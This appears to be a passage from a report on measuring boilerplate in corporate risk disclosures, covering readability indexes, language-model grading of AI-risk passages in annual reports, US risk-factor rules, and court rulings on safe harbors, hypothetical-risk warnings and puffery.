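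The Fog index rates the better sentence here as more readable, but for a doubtful reason. Its score implies that people need a university degree to understand "Natural disasters could disrupt our operations", when the problem with that sentence is that it is too easy to write. *Quantifying accounting* (2016), a set of teaching slides from Lancaster University, points out that long words aren't always difficult and short words in short sentences aren't always easy.

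Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald made a more damaging criticism in *Measuring readability in financial disclosures* (2014). Many of the words that Fog counts as complex in company reports, such as "company", "management" and "operations", are familiar to investors. They suggested using the filing's file size instead. This is easy to measure and requires no judgments about vocabulary, but it is closer to a measure of length than of readability.

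The Bog index, which comes from a commercial editing program called StyleWriter, tries to judge words more sensibly. It adds penalties for long sentences and for difficult or unfamiliar words, then subtracts credit for features that make writing livelier. In outline,

Bog = sentence penalty + word penalty − credit for lively writing,

and a higher score means a harder text. Because the program has its own lists of difficult words, "company" need not count against a writer merely for having three syllables. But the lists also make the score harder for outsiders to reproduce than Fog, which anyone can calculate with a pencil.

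Neither index distinguishes a difficult subject from a bad explanation. Lang and Stice-Lawrence note that a company disclosing more about hedging and financial instruments will almost inevitably get a higher Fog score. A rule that forced companies to explain a complicated risk for the first time could therefore seem to make their reports worse.

### From topic models to language models

A score for a whole document doesn't show which subjects contain the boilerplate, so Dyer and colleagues used a topic model, software that groups words that often appear in the same documents, such as "debt", "loan" and "revolving". The model sorted the contents of the reports into 150 topics. The researchers then assigned each paragraph to its main topic and calculated boilerplate, specificity and stickiness for each topic.

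The researchers tested the topics by giving two people sets of six words, five from one topic and one intruder. Their choices of intruder matched the model's 86 and 89 percent of the time, more often than when the model used 200 or 250 topics. So the topics mostly made sense to people, but the model doesn't measure how firm a promise is. Before running it, the researchers removed extremely common words, including "will", "may" and "shall". This does little harm when the aim is to find paragraphs about debt, but those words often distinguish a commitment from a possibility.

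Large language models can take account of such words, because they process whole passages. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to grade what UK-listed companies write about AI. They collected 9,821 annual reports, extracted passages mentioning AI along with the surrounding paragraphs, and had the model label each passage as describing, for example, a risk or the company's own use of AI. The model then graded how substantive those passages were:

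| Grade | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, boilerplate | Nothing that couldn't appear unchanged in any report | AI is changing quickly and might affect the business |
| 2, moderate | A specific area of risk, without a mechanism or a response | AI regulation may affect the company's legal obligations |
| 3, substantive | A specific mechanism, with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date |

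This is closer than a count of names to what a human reader would ask. The mention of the meeting with Acme Labs in Denver should get a low grade, because it contains no description of a risk or a control. In 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but Jaworski and Sutton classed only 4.3 percent of all reports as substantive on the subject.

That second figure probably makes the reports look worse than they are, because their scoring rule gives each report the grade that most of its passages have, with ties going to the higher grade. A report with four boilerplate passages and three substantive ones would count as boilerplate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage about AI risk could be well above 4.3 percent.

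Jaworski and Sutton checked the model's labels against 474 passages that a person had labeled. The model found 97 percent of the passages about risk, and 82 percent of the passages it labeled as risk were about risk. It did much worse on rare cases. It labeled 40 passages as describing harm AI had already caused, and all 40 labels were wrong, so the researchers reviewed every passage with that label by hand.

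Only one person labeled the passages used in the check, so there is no way to know how often two people would have agreed. The researchers also reviewed each disagreement between that person and the model before settling on the right answer. This would correct the person's slips but not any mistakes the person and the model shared. A model can also be good at recognizing passages about risk but poor at judging whether they are substantive. Testing the grades properly would require several people to grade the same passages independently.

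Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev use a language model differently in *Bloated Disclosures*, one of the papers cited in *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024). They have ChatGPT summarize a company's disclosure and treat the reduction in length as a sign of "bloat":

bloat = (length of original − length of summary) ÷ length of original.

If the model reduces 10,000 words to 3,000, the bloat is 0.70. This measure can detect padding that a specificity score misses. Three pages of river levels going back to 1950 would score very highly for specificity, but a sensible summary might cover them in one sentence. However, an empty statement can have very little bloat, because a summary could hardly shorten a sentence like "We take steps to protect our premises."

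The result also depends on what the model leaves out. If a summary drops a sentence that investors needed, the original will look bloated when it isn't. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the summaries explain share price movements as well as the full documents do. They also have to keep the model and its instructions fixed, since a newer model might write shorter summaries of the same filings, which would make companies seem to have become wordier.

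### Exact terms and small groups

Measures of shared phrasing count standard wording as a sign that a text says little, even though standard terms can be the most exact ones available. "Level 4", the engineering term from the Cruise case, is an example. If most driverless-car companies used the same sentence about Level 4 autonomy, these measures would class it as boilerplate. Entity-recognition software might also miss the term, since it isn't a person, place, date or sum of money.

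Researchers could make an exception for terms that a law or technical standard defines. But someone would have to list these terms and decide whether each company was using them in their defined sense. A company could also use an exact term in an empty sentence, such as one saying it "may consider" a named standard.

The small number of frontier AI frameworks creates another difficulty. Greece had the fewest documents of any country in Lang and Stice-Lawrence's study, with 109 annual reports, while Williams and Freund's count implies that only about a dozen developers have frameworks. With 12 documents and a 75 percent cut-off, a phrase counts as boilerplate only if at least nine companies use it. If exactly nine use it and one of them rewords it, the phrase no longer counts, and any sentence that was boilerplate only because of that phrase drops out of the other eight companies' scores.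 Companies that answer the same statutory questions may also repeat the statute's language, which would look like copying from one another.

Specificity and stickiness don't have this problem, because a researcher can calculate them from one company's documents. A dozen frameworks are also few enough for people to read in full. Two readers could independently list every promise, noting who has to act, by when, and what evidence would show a breach, then compare lists. That would be far too slow for 87,608 annual reports, but it would directly examine the commitments that adherence liability covers.

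## Risk factors in US annual reports since 2005

US companies warned about their own risks both before and after the law required it, so researchers can apply these measures to both periods. Before 2005, companies had to list risks mainly when they offered securities to the public. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave others a reason to publish warnings voluntarily, because it protected a company's forecasts from lawsuits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied them. The SEC then made risk warnings compulsory in annual reports.

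### What the SEC asked for

Item 1A of Form 10-K, the annual report that most US public companies file, requires companies to disclose their risk factors. In November 2004, the SEC proposed that each company "describe the most significant factors that may adversely affect" its business, finances or future performance, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury. The final rule let companies choose which risks to include. It called for plain English, discouraged boilerplate and required quarterly updates when risks changed materially. The SEC exempted smaller companies.

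Companies did not have to estimate how likely a risk was or how much it might cost them (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013, *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*). Critics expected companies to list every conceivable problem in vague terms, and some did. In 2009 the gun maker Remington Arms warned that weather and other "Acts of God" might destroy its warehoused inventory, and that risks it didn't yet know about might also harm the business.

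Atkins was an SEC commissioner when the agency adopted the rule. In February 2026 he recalled that regulators had expected "two or three pages", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). He blames the extra length on risk-averse lawyers who "dump the kitchen sink in", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Eyes More Limited Corporate Risk Reporting* (2025). This is one regulator's recollection after 20 years, and he now wants to shorten the section, but the request for the "most significant" factors does suggest that the SEC wanted a short list.

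### How the reports grew

By 2024, the annual reports of Fortune 500 companies contained an average of about 13 pages of risk-related material, according to a count cited in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*. The rest of the annual report grew too. Dyer and colleagues examined 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies and found that the median length rose from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013.

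Three of their 150 topics accounted for virtually all of that growth: risk factors, companies' internal financial controls and the valuation of their assets. Each topic expanded sharply when a new rule on it took effect. Dyer and colleagues also found that business complexity, litigation risk and other company characteristics helped to explain why some companies wrote longer reports than others, but not why reports in general had grown.

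This may not contradict Atkins, because a mandate and a fear of lawsuits can work together. When a rule requires companies to disclose their significant risks, leaving one out becomes a violation, so a cautious lawyer may write ten pages. Measures that compare litigation risk between companies also can't detect a fear that all companies share. Dyer and colleagues have good evidence about which rules prompted the extra text, but not about why companies responded at such length.

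They also found that companies added text even where a new requirement seemed less relevant to them. These additions were especially repetitive and generic, though less so on asset values, where companies seemed more willing to tailor their disclosures. Liability for omissions would produce this pattern, but so would a compliance department that fills in every required section without much thought.

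Over the same period, boilerplate and stickiness rose while specificity fell. Specificity can fall even if companies keep all their precise sentences, because adding vaguer text lowers the average. Suppose a 20,000-word report has 60 named entities per thousand words, and the company adds a 10,000-word risk section with 30 per thousand. The report now contains 1,500 entities instead of 1,200, but its average falls to 50 per thousand. Dyer and colleagues found that the three growing topics were less specific than the rest of the report and contributed significantly to the overall decline. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, advises caution in drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study.

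### Companies with more reason to fear lawsuits

Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, tested more directly whether the threat of lawsuits changes what companies write. They first estimated each company's chance of facing a securities class action in a given year from its size, share returns, trading volume, industry and other characteristics. The average chance was 2.3 percent, but 13.1 percent in the riskiest tenth of companies.

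They then drew two random samples. The high-risk sample had 181 companies that had ranked in the riskiest 10% at least once between 1996 and 2004. The low-risk sample had 112 companies that had stayed in the safest 60% throughout that period. They extracted the voluntary warnings by hand, because companies had no standard place to put them, and followed both groups through 2010.

They counted the words in each company's warnings and calculated the Fog index. To measure repetition, they used

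resemblance = three-word phrases found in both years' texts ÷ different three-word phrases found in either.

"Floods could close our factory" and "Floods could close our warehouse" contain four different three-word phrases between them and share two, so their resemblance is 0.50. Resemblance is a stricter measure than cosine similarity, which is 0.80 for the same pair.

The medians below come from Nelson and Pritchard's data, with the word counts converted from logarithms.

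| | Low-risk companies, 1996–2004 | Low-risk companies, 2005–2010 | High-risk companies, 1996–2004 | High-risk companies, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 240 | 2,600 | 2,250 | 5,400 |
| Resemblance to previous year | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Fog index | 23.0 | 20.9 | 21.4 | 21.7 |

While disclosure was voluntary, the companies most likely to be sued wrote far longer risk disclosures, revised them more and used more readable language. Company size or general writing habits could explain some of this, so the researchers controlled for size, growth, auditor, the style of the managers' discussion elsewhere in the report and several other factors. High-risk companies still wrote about 3.7 times as many words as low-risk ones. Their Fog scores, which are lower for more readable text, were about 1.8 points lower, and their disclosures resembled the previous year's significantly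 less.

After the mandate, high-risk companies wrote only about twice as much as low-risk ones, and the difference in readability was no longer statistically significant. Nelson and Pritchard also found no significant difference in repetition when they excluded 2005, the year low-risk companies had to write a lot of new text. With that year included, high-risk companies appeared to repeat themselves more than low-risk ones.

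In the abstract of the published version, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) attribute the convergence to improvements by low-risk companies. The medians support this for length and readability. But low-risk companies soon returned to their old level of repetition, while the high-risk median rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Part of the gap may have closed because high-risk companies, which had revised most, started to revise less.

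High-risk companies' warnings were also getting longer years before the SEC required any. Their median length was 265 words in 1996. By 2000 the warnings were about half as long as the managers' discussion of the company's finances, and the ratio then leveled off. This supports Atkins's view that liability makes risk sections longer, at least for companies with a real prospect of being sued.

### Did liability make the warnings vaguer?

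Nelson and Pritchard found that during the voluntary period, the companies with the most to fear from liability wrote better warnings by all three measures. This is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that liability makes companies write badly. The 1995 statute offers a plausible explanation. A warning had to be meaningful to protect a forecast, and the congressional report on the statute said that boilerplate would not be enough. This gave companies a legal reason to write something substantive, as the penalty for inadequate content does in the earlier model.

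But none of the three measures detects vagueness. A company could add 2,000 readable, freshly written words without naming a single customer, factory or date. The researchers treated longer warnings as more meaningful, which is reasonable when some companies write almost nothing but less convincing when the typical section runs to thousands of words.

The comparison between companies also has a weakness. Nelson and Pritchard's estimates of litigation risk depend partly on share returns, because lawsuits tend to follow sharp falls in the share price. A company whose shares have just collapsed probably has more bad news to describe, whether or not it fears a lawsuit.

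They therefore also looked at changes in a company's own litigation risk. In the voluntary period, a rise of ten percentage points in the estimated chance of a lawsuit went with about 120 extra words, but they found no evidence that the text became more readable or less repetitive. The evidence that liability increases length is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

When litigation risk fell, companies kept the extra words. Nelson and Pritchard had predicted that companies would tend to keep an old warning even when it no longer gave them much protection, because keeping it has almost no downside. They expected companies to drop only warnings that had become obviously irrelevant, such as those about the "Year 2000" computer bug after 2000. If companies add a paragraph after every scare and rarely delete one, the section will keep growing even if the average threat of litigation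 stays the same.

These results apply to warnings, which expose a company to little liability for failing to do what it said it would. They can't show whether a company would replace "every March" with "periodically" in a promise because it feared breaking it.

### Whether investors learn anything

Despite examples like Remington's acts of God, there is good evidence that risk sections were informative in their early years. Campbell and colleagues studied the compulsory sections, which made up 11 percent of the words in an average annual report. They sorted risk-related words into five groups: financial, tax, legal, other economy-wide risks and other company-specific risks. Companies that seemed more exposed to one kind of risk gave it a larger share of the section, which wouldn't have happened if they had all copied the same list.

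They then estimated how much risk disclosure investors would expect from each company and treated anything beyond that as news. When a company disclosed more than expected, its share price tended to fall around the filing date, and its shares were then more volatile and moved more with the overall market. After accounting for the higher risk, the researchers found a narrower gap between the shares' buying and selling prices, which suggests that the disclosure reduced differences in what investors knew.

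Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences with risk-related words throughout annual reports from 1994 to 2007. As Nelson and Pritchard summarize their results, an increase in such sentences was associated with more volatile share prices and heavier trading around the filing date. Analysts' forecast revisions also became more volatile. Investors seem to have concluded that these companies were riskier than they had thought. Hope and colleagues found that markets reacted more strongly to specific risk sections, which suggests that the details mattered as well as the number of warnings.

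*Lazy Prices*, a study by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, found that when companies changed their annual reports substantially, their shares tended to have lower returns in the following months. Yet prices hardly reacted when the reports came out. The changes seem to have contained bad news that most investors missed at first. One possible explanation is that readers easily miss a new paragraph when most of the text around it is the same as last year's.

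The main evidence of decline comes from Beatty, Cheng and Zhang's *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019), which found weaker market reactions to risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. This is compatible with the more favorable studies, because Campbell and colleagues' data end in 2008 and Kravet and Muslu's end in 2007. Investors may have learned a lot when companies first wrote these sections and less as the warnings accumulated.

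More recent evidence is thin. Choi (2026), in *How Much of a 10-K Matters?*, trained software to link words in the filings of 94 Nasdaq-100 companies to share returns and volatility. For the whole group, the software classified volatility correctly 90 percent of the time using only the risk section and 92 percent using the full report. The full report also gave better results for returns, but the risk section gave better results on both measures for Nvidia alone. These findings may not apply to ordinary companies, since the index favors those that have done well. The software also treated words such as "forearm" as signals of rising volatility, so it may have learned some coincidences.

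### Warnings that make forecasts safer

The mandate also seems to have changed what companies said outside the risk section. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Allen Huang, Amy Zang and a former doctoral student compared companies that had disclosed their risks voluntarily with "late disclosers", which began only when the SEC forced them to. The late disclosers then published more forward-looking statements, such as forecasts of future performance.

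The researchers attribute this to managers seeing the compulsory warnings as protection for their forecasts. Late disclosers that shareholders had previously sued increased their forward-looking statements especially sharply, which fits this explanation. The protection is valuable because 57 percent of securities class actions filed from 2004 to 2018 involved allegedly misleading qualitative statements about the future.

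HKUST presents the additional forecasts as an unintended benefit for investors. They may well be, but investors benefit only if the forecasts are reasonably accurate. Nearly all of the increase came from optimistic forecasts, and the number of pessimistic ones hardly changed. If the warnings mainly make managers feel safer making optimistic forecasts, companies with longer risk sections could end up giving investors a less balanced picture.

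This also gives companies a reason to keep warnings that nobody reads. The Remington paragraph about acts of God told investors very little about the company, but a lawyer might still value it if it could help defend an optimistic sales forecast.

### AI risk in recent filings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* searched more than 30,000 US annual reports for AI-related terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk sections rose from 4 percent in reports for 2020 to 43 percent in reports for 2024.

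In the 2024 reports, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, and only 7 percent did the reverse. AI can harm a company whether or not it uses AI itself. The energy technology company Baker Hughes, for example, warned that attackers were using AI to make cyberattacks more sophisticated. Some of the 26 percent may also have added a warning to be safe because such warnings were fashionable.

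The researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 of the companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common subjects. The large technology companies tended to attribute wider social harms to misuse by others and to describe problems with their own systems in general terms. Meta warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and gave no assurance that AI would benefit its business. Cognizant, an IT services company, was somewhat more specific, saying that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias could be costly enough to reduce its profit margins.

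None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, although the sample included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that are material to investors, so a company could omit a serious danger to the public if it didn't expect the danger to affect its business. The researchers suggest that fear of liability may also have discouraged disclosure. They judged boilerplate to be common in all their groups of companies but did not measure it systematically.

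Jaworski and Sutton used software to grade the passages they collected from UK annual reports. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Of the 2025 reports that mentioned it, the software graded 10.4 percent as substantive, 78.5 percent as moderate and about 11 percent as boilerplate. The typical report in this group therefore named a recognizable risk but gave little detail about it.

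The substantive share has stayed at around 10 percent since 2023, while the number of reports mentioning AI risk has grown quickly. So disclosures haven't become noticeably vaguer, and the newcomers have mostly written in as much detail as the companies that started earlier.

Jaworski and Sutton mention liability as one possible reason for this lack of detail. Companies may also have immature systems for managing AI risk, or they may simply want to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Annual reports may favor cautious language about any new risk. The text alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

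Shareholder class actions are much rarer in Britain than in the United States, yet mentions of AI risk rose to about the same level in both, which is some evidence against a purely legal explanation. Publicity about ChatGPT and imitation between companies could explain the rise without lawsuits. The comparison is rough because the studies used different search terms and covered different kinds of companies.

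Regulation may still affect whether a company mentions AI risk. In 2025, 57.8 percent of reports from companies on London's Main Market mentioned it, compared with 6.4 percent from companies on AIM, which has lighter governance rules. But AIM companies are also generally smaller, so they may have less exposure to AI or fewer people to write about it.

### Why no study isolates liability

A clean test would change some companies' liability but not their disclosure duties or anything else. The 2005 mandate instead applied to most public companies at once and came with other changes to the rules for public offerings, soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had imposed new reporting duties. It also meant that SEC staff would review the risk sections and could ask companies to improve them. The exempt companies are a poor comparison group because they were smaller.

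The effect of private lawsuits is also hard to separate from the effect of SEC review. Investors who sued Credit Suisse over its exposure to mortgage-backed securities relied heavily on an SEC letter criticizing the bank's 2007 annual report, including its risk section. The bank settled in 2011 for $70 million, according to Campbell and colleagues. A company that improves its risk section after an SEC letter may be responding to the SEC, to the possibility of a lawsuit that uses the letter, or to both.

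Imitation can make liability's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose one company adds a warning about pandemics because it fears a lawsuit, and 500 others copy it. Liability would have affected all 501 companies, but a comparison of high-risk and low-risk companies would show very little of that effect. Such copying may partly explain the convergence after 2005.

Nelson and Pritchard found little sign of word-for-word copying between the companies in their sample, whose average resemblance was only 0.02. But those companies came from many industries, and lawyers are more likely to borrow from a client's competitors. McClane found that prospectuses overlapped by about 47 percent with others in the same industry. He used a different measure, but his result suggests that the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Neither measure would detect a company that copied another's choice of risks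 but described them in its own words.

Researchers can also use court decisions, as Cazier, McMullin and Treu did to study the risk-factor language that judges accept. The Macquarie ruling of 2024 limited investors' ability to sue over omissions without changing what the SEC requires companies to disclose, but it is hard to use as a test of how liability affects risk sections. It applied to every company at the same time, while companies were rapidly adding warnings about AI. Longer risk sections after the ruling would not show that liability had no effect, since they might have grown even more without the ruling.

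## Safe harbors, puffery and what courts reward

Researchers can't isolate how liability affects risk sections, but judges explain in their opinions which sentences investors can sue over, and company lawyers read those opinions before drafting the next report. American courts officially give no credit for boilerplate but tolerate a good deal of it in practice, and a specific sentence sometimes creates more legal risk for a company than a vague one.

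### How the 1995 safe harbor works

Congress included a safe harbor for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act because of concerns that lawsuits were discouraging managers from sharing useful forecasts. The main provision, *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case over a forecast that investors can't challenge.

Suppose the manufacturer beside the river predicts revenue of $50 million for next year but takes in only $30 million, and investors sue. The court first has to decide whether the prediction was a forward-looking statement. It clearly was, because the definition covers projections of revenue, earnings and other financial items, as well as management's plans for future operations, statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. But if the company had written "Now that we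 have raised the flood wall, we expect revenue of $50 million", investors could still sue over the claim about the wall, because it is about something the company says it has already done.

The court then checks the exclusions. The safe harbor doesn't cover forecasts in an initial public offering, a tender offer or financial statements prepared under standard accounting principles. The prospectuses in McClane's study therefore fell outside the safe harbor. A company also loses protection for three years after certain criminal convictions or after a government order finding that it broke the antifraud rules.

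If no exclusion applies, the manufacturer has two main defenses. The first is that it labeled the forecast as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results differ materially from the forecast. On an earnings call, the speaker can refer listeners to a written document that contains the warnings, which is one reason companies value the risk section of the annual report.

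The congressional report on the law, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, told courts applying this defense to examine only the warning and ignore the speaker's state of mind. Taken literally, this instruction protects even a manager who knows the forecast is false, if the warnings are good enough. A law-review comment, *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012), argued for a narrower reading that would protect investors better.

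The other defense concerns knowledge. Even if the warnings were useless, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. When the company itself made the forecast, they must show that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge. Recklessness, which can be enough in other securities fraud cases, is not enough here. (California's SB 53 has a different exception, for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.)

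Investors have to defeat both defenses, so a company can write poor warnings and still win. But companies have good reason to want the warning defense, because a judge can often apply it just by reading the documents, before investors get access to the company's internal emails.

Courts had developed a similar rule, the bespeaks-caution doctrine, before 1995. In a 1993 case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, investors objected to a prospectus that expressed confidence that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The same prospectus warned at length that the casino might not, and the court held that these warnings made the optimistic statement immaterial. The doctrine still matters for offerings that the statute excludes. It requires the warning to relate specifically to the risk in question, according to a June 2026 survey of recent cases by the law firm Katten.

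### When a warning is meaningful

The statute doesn't define "meaningful", so judges have had to. In *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in 2004, investors sued Baxter, a maker of medical products whose share price fell after it released disappointing results in July 2002. They said its earlier forecasts had ignored problems it already knew about. The trial court dismissed the case because Baxter had attached warnings to the forecasts.

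Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the appeals court, revived the investors' lawsuit against Baxter. He accepted that Baxter had tailored its warnings to its own business, but he could not tell whether they covered the risks Baxter had considered important at the time. The warnings had also stayed the same while, according to the investors, the risks had changed. As Perkins Coie's *Securities and Corporate Governance Litigation Group Update* explains, the court therefore held that the investors needed discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, before anyone could decide whether the warnings were meaningful.

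This worried companies, since a safe harbor that applies only after years of expensive litigation doesn't protect them much. But in 2007 the law firm Paul, Weiss, which defends companies, wrote that fears of the safe harbor's demise had not come true.

Slayton v. American Express, decided by the Second Circuit in 2010, is the best-known case in which a company's warning failed. In May 2001 American Express disclosed a $182 million loss on high-yield investments and said it expected much smaller losses for the rest of the year. In July it announced a further charge of more than $800 million. Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA* quotes the company's earlier warning that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could cause further losses.

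The court found this too vague. According to Posner, a lawyer at Cooley, the problem was that American Express knew of a major, specific risk, rising defaults on the bonds underlying some of its investments, and didn't mention it. Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements* adds that the company had used the same warning in January, before the $182 million loss, and hadn't updated it to reflect what had happened since.

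American Express won anyway. The court called it a "close case" but held that the investors hadn't alleged enough facts to show that the company knew its forecast was false. *Slayton* is often cited as a caution against boilerplate, and the National Law Review notes that it established that companies have the burden of showing that their warnings are meaningful. But a lawyer could also conclude from the result that a company can give a vague warning and still win if nobody can prove what its executives knew.

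A recent decision suggests that the standard for a meaningful warning isn't very high. In April 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed a suit against the database company MongoDB, whose growth had slowed after it changed its pricing. Katten presents the case as a model of specific drafting. MongoDB had warned that customers might use Atlas, its main product, "more slowly than we expect", and had disclosed that some customers had already declined to renew their subscriptions. This is clearly better than saying only that demand may fall. But the passages that Katten quotes contain no figures or dates, and almost any company that sells software by subscription could use them after changing the product's name.

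### Warnings about something that has already happened

Companies can also be sued for warning that something *could* happen when it already has. In 2018 Google discovered a bug that had exposed users' data over three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept quiet about the bug, and its filings warned that privacy problems could cause harm. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held in 2021 that investors had plausibly alleged that this was misleading.

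The same court ruled similarly on Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might improperly obtain its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that it didn't know at the time whether the incident had damaged its reputation. The court said the warning was misleading because the breach had already happened, whatever consequences Facebook expected.

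Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in November 2024. Later that month the Court dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning it should not have accepted the case. It did not rule on the legal question, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands and other appeals courts remain free to disagree. In 2015, the Sixth Circuit had already taken a view more favorable to companies, writing that risk disclosures "are inherently prospective in nature" and aren't meant to tell investors about current harms.

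The latest and most detailed decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc* (2026). Funko makes vinyl figurines of film and television characters, and many become unsellable once a film is forgotten. In 2022 it moved its stock to a new warehouse in Arizona before the warehouse's software was ready. According to the investors, workers tracked boxes with spreadsheets and handwritten notes, and hundreds of shipping containers sat in the parking lot. One supervisor estimated that 30 percent of the inventory sent to Arizona was already dead stock. In November, the share price fell 59 percent the day after Funko disclosed how much its costs and inventory had grown.

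The court had to assume these allegations were true because there had been no trial. It treated Funko's statements very differently depending on their wording.

| What Funko told investors in 2022 | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Its inventory was "generally high quality" | Puffery, so investors can't sue |
| "We could have excess inventory" if sales fell short of forecasts | Investors can sue, because Funko allegedly had excess inventory already |
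| It had delayed its new software until 2023, and further delays could harm the business | Not misleading, because Funko had disclosed the delay and no further one had yet happened |
| It would need more distribution capacity "down the road", but probably not within 12 months | A forecast, protected by the safe harbor |

Funko argued that the safe harbor also covered its inventory warning, since risk warnings are about the future. The court disagreed because a warning that something could happen implies that it hasn't happened yet, which is a claim about the present. Investors therefore didn't need to show actual knowledge to get past the safe harbor. They still had to show that the executives intended to mislead them or were deliberately reckless, and the court found their allegations sufficient.

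The inventory warning mentioned that Funko had written off $16.8 million of slow-moving stock in 2019, the kind of detail that raises a specificity score. The court counted this detail against Funko because describing the old problem suggested to investors that nothing similar was happening now.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) predicted that the decision would be controversial, and the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* supported Funko's request for a rehearing. The court refused in September 2026 and added to its opinion that the case against Funko was even clearer than those against Alphabet and Facebook, because the harm had already occurred and was continuing. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), a commentary for corporate lawyers, expects such claims to be a low priority for the SEC at present, which leaves them mostly to private investors.

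The Second Circuit reached a similar result in 2025 in a suit against Peloton, the exercise-bike company. Peloton had warned that it might have excess inventory and need to sell at a discount, when both were allegedly already happening. Katten notes that the court didn't address the safe harbor, so it is less clear in the Second Circuit than in the Ninth whether such warnings can ever qualify for it.

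### When a specific warning misleads

A number in a warning can also make it misleading. A New York court gave the example of a company warning that the price of its main raw material may rise above $5 next quarter. A reader would reasonably infer that the price is below $5 now, so the warning is misleading if the price is already $6. A warning that "input prices may rise" implies much less about the current price. Another judge of the same court quoted this reasoning in a 2024 decision about the cybersecurity disclosures of SolarWinds, a software company. He added that very precise warnings can help attackers.

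A warning can also fall short by leaving out a number. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, warned investors that it was moving from sensors for driverless cars toward cheaper ones for driver-assistance systems, and that its average selling price would fall. In February 2026 a court agreed that this wasn't boilerplate but let the case proceed, because Hesai hadn't said how much smaller the profit margins were on the cheaper sensors.

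A company in Funko's position could protect itself by publishing the number of unsold figurines. Its lawyer might prefer to write "we have experienced, and may continue to experience, inventory problems". That sentence is true and no longer implies that everything is fine, but investors learn almost nothing from it about how bad the problems are. They can cite *Hesai* against this sort of drafting, though one trial court's ruling on a prospectus doesn't bind other courts.

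### Silence after Macquarie

Saying nothing would often be safer still, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert. It declined to decide when a statement is misleading enough to count as a half-truth, so lower courts still have to work that out in cases like Funko's.

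The Funko investors argued that the company should have disclosed more about the chaos in its warehouse. The Ninth Circuit cited *Macquarie* and rejected this argument, because Funko had no general duty to describe the warehouse and what it did say about it was either accurate or puffery. The omitted facts could support a claim only where they made one of Funko's warnings misleading.

Together, *Macquarie* and the hypothetical-risk cases give companies an odd incentive to leave out a risk that has already occurred rather than describe it as hypothetical. A company whose factory has flooded can disclose the flood, warn that floods "could" occur, or drop the subject. The warning exposes it to a lawsuit. Dropping the subject may break the SEC's disclosure rules, but it often leaves investors with no half-truth to sue over. For example, Funko warned in May and August 2022 that its information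 systems might fail, and investors can now sue over both warnings. Its November report had no warning about technology, so investors had nothing in that report to challenge on this point. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Funko left the warning out for legal reasons.

### Puffery and codes of conduct

The rule on puffery protects vagueness more directly. Courts assume that investors discount words like "good" and "well-regarded" because they know executives are optimistic. Alphabet lost on its risk warnings but benefited from this rule. While the company was concealing the bug, executives described Google's privacy program as "very robust and strong", and the Ninth Circuit held that nobody could sue over the phrase.

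Judges apply the same reasoning to a company's account of its own standards. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its code of business conduct after an earlier scandal. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports. Investors argued that the code had misled them about the company's ethics. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because a code of conduct expresses aspirations. The court reasoned that if breaking a code made the code fraudulent, almost any executive misconduct could become securities fraud.

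In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit considered a health insurer's statements about legal compliance. Cigna had said it had policies and procedures for complying with regulations, and its code of ethics stressed the importance of doing so. In 2016 the US government temporarily barred it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. The court called Cigna's statements "a textbook example of puffery". It found them too generic for investors to rely on, and noted that Cigna had also acknowledged how complicated the regulations were.

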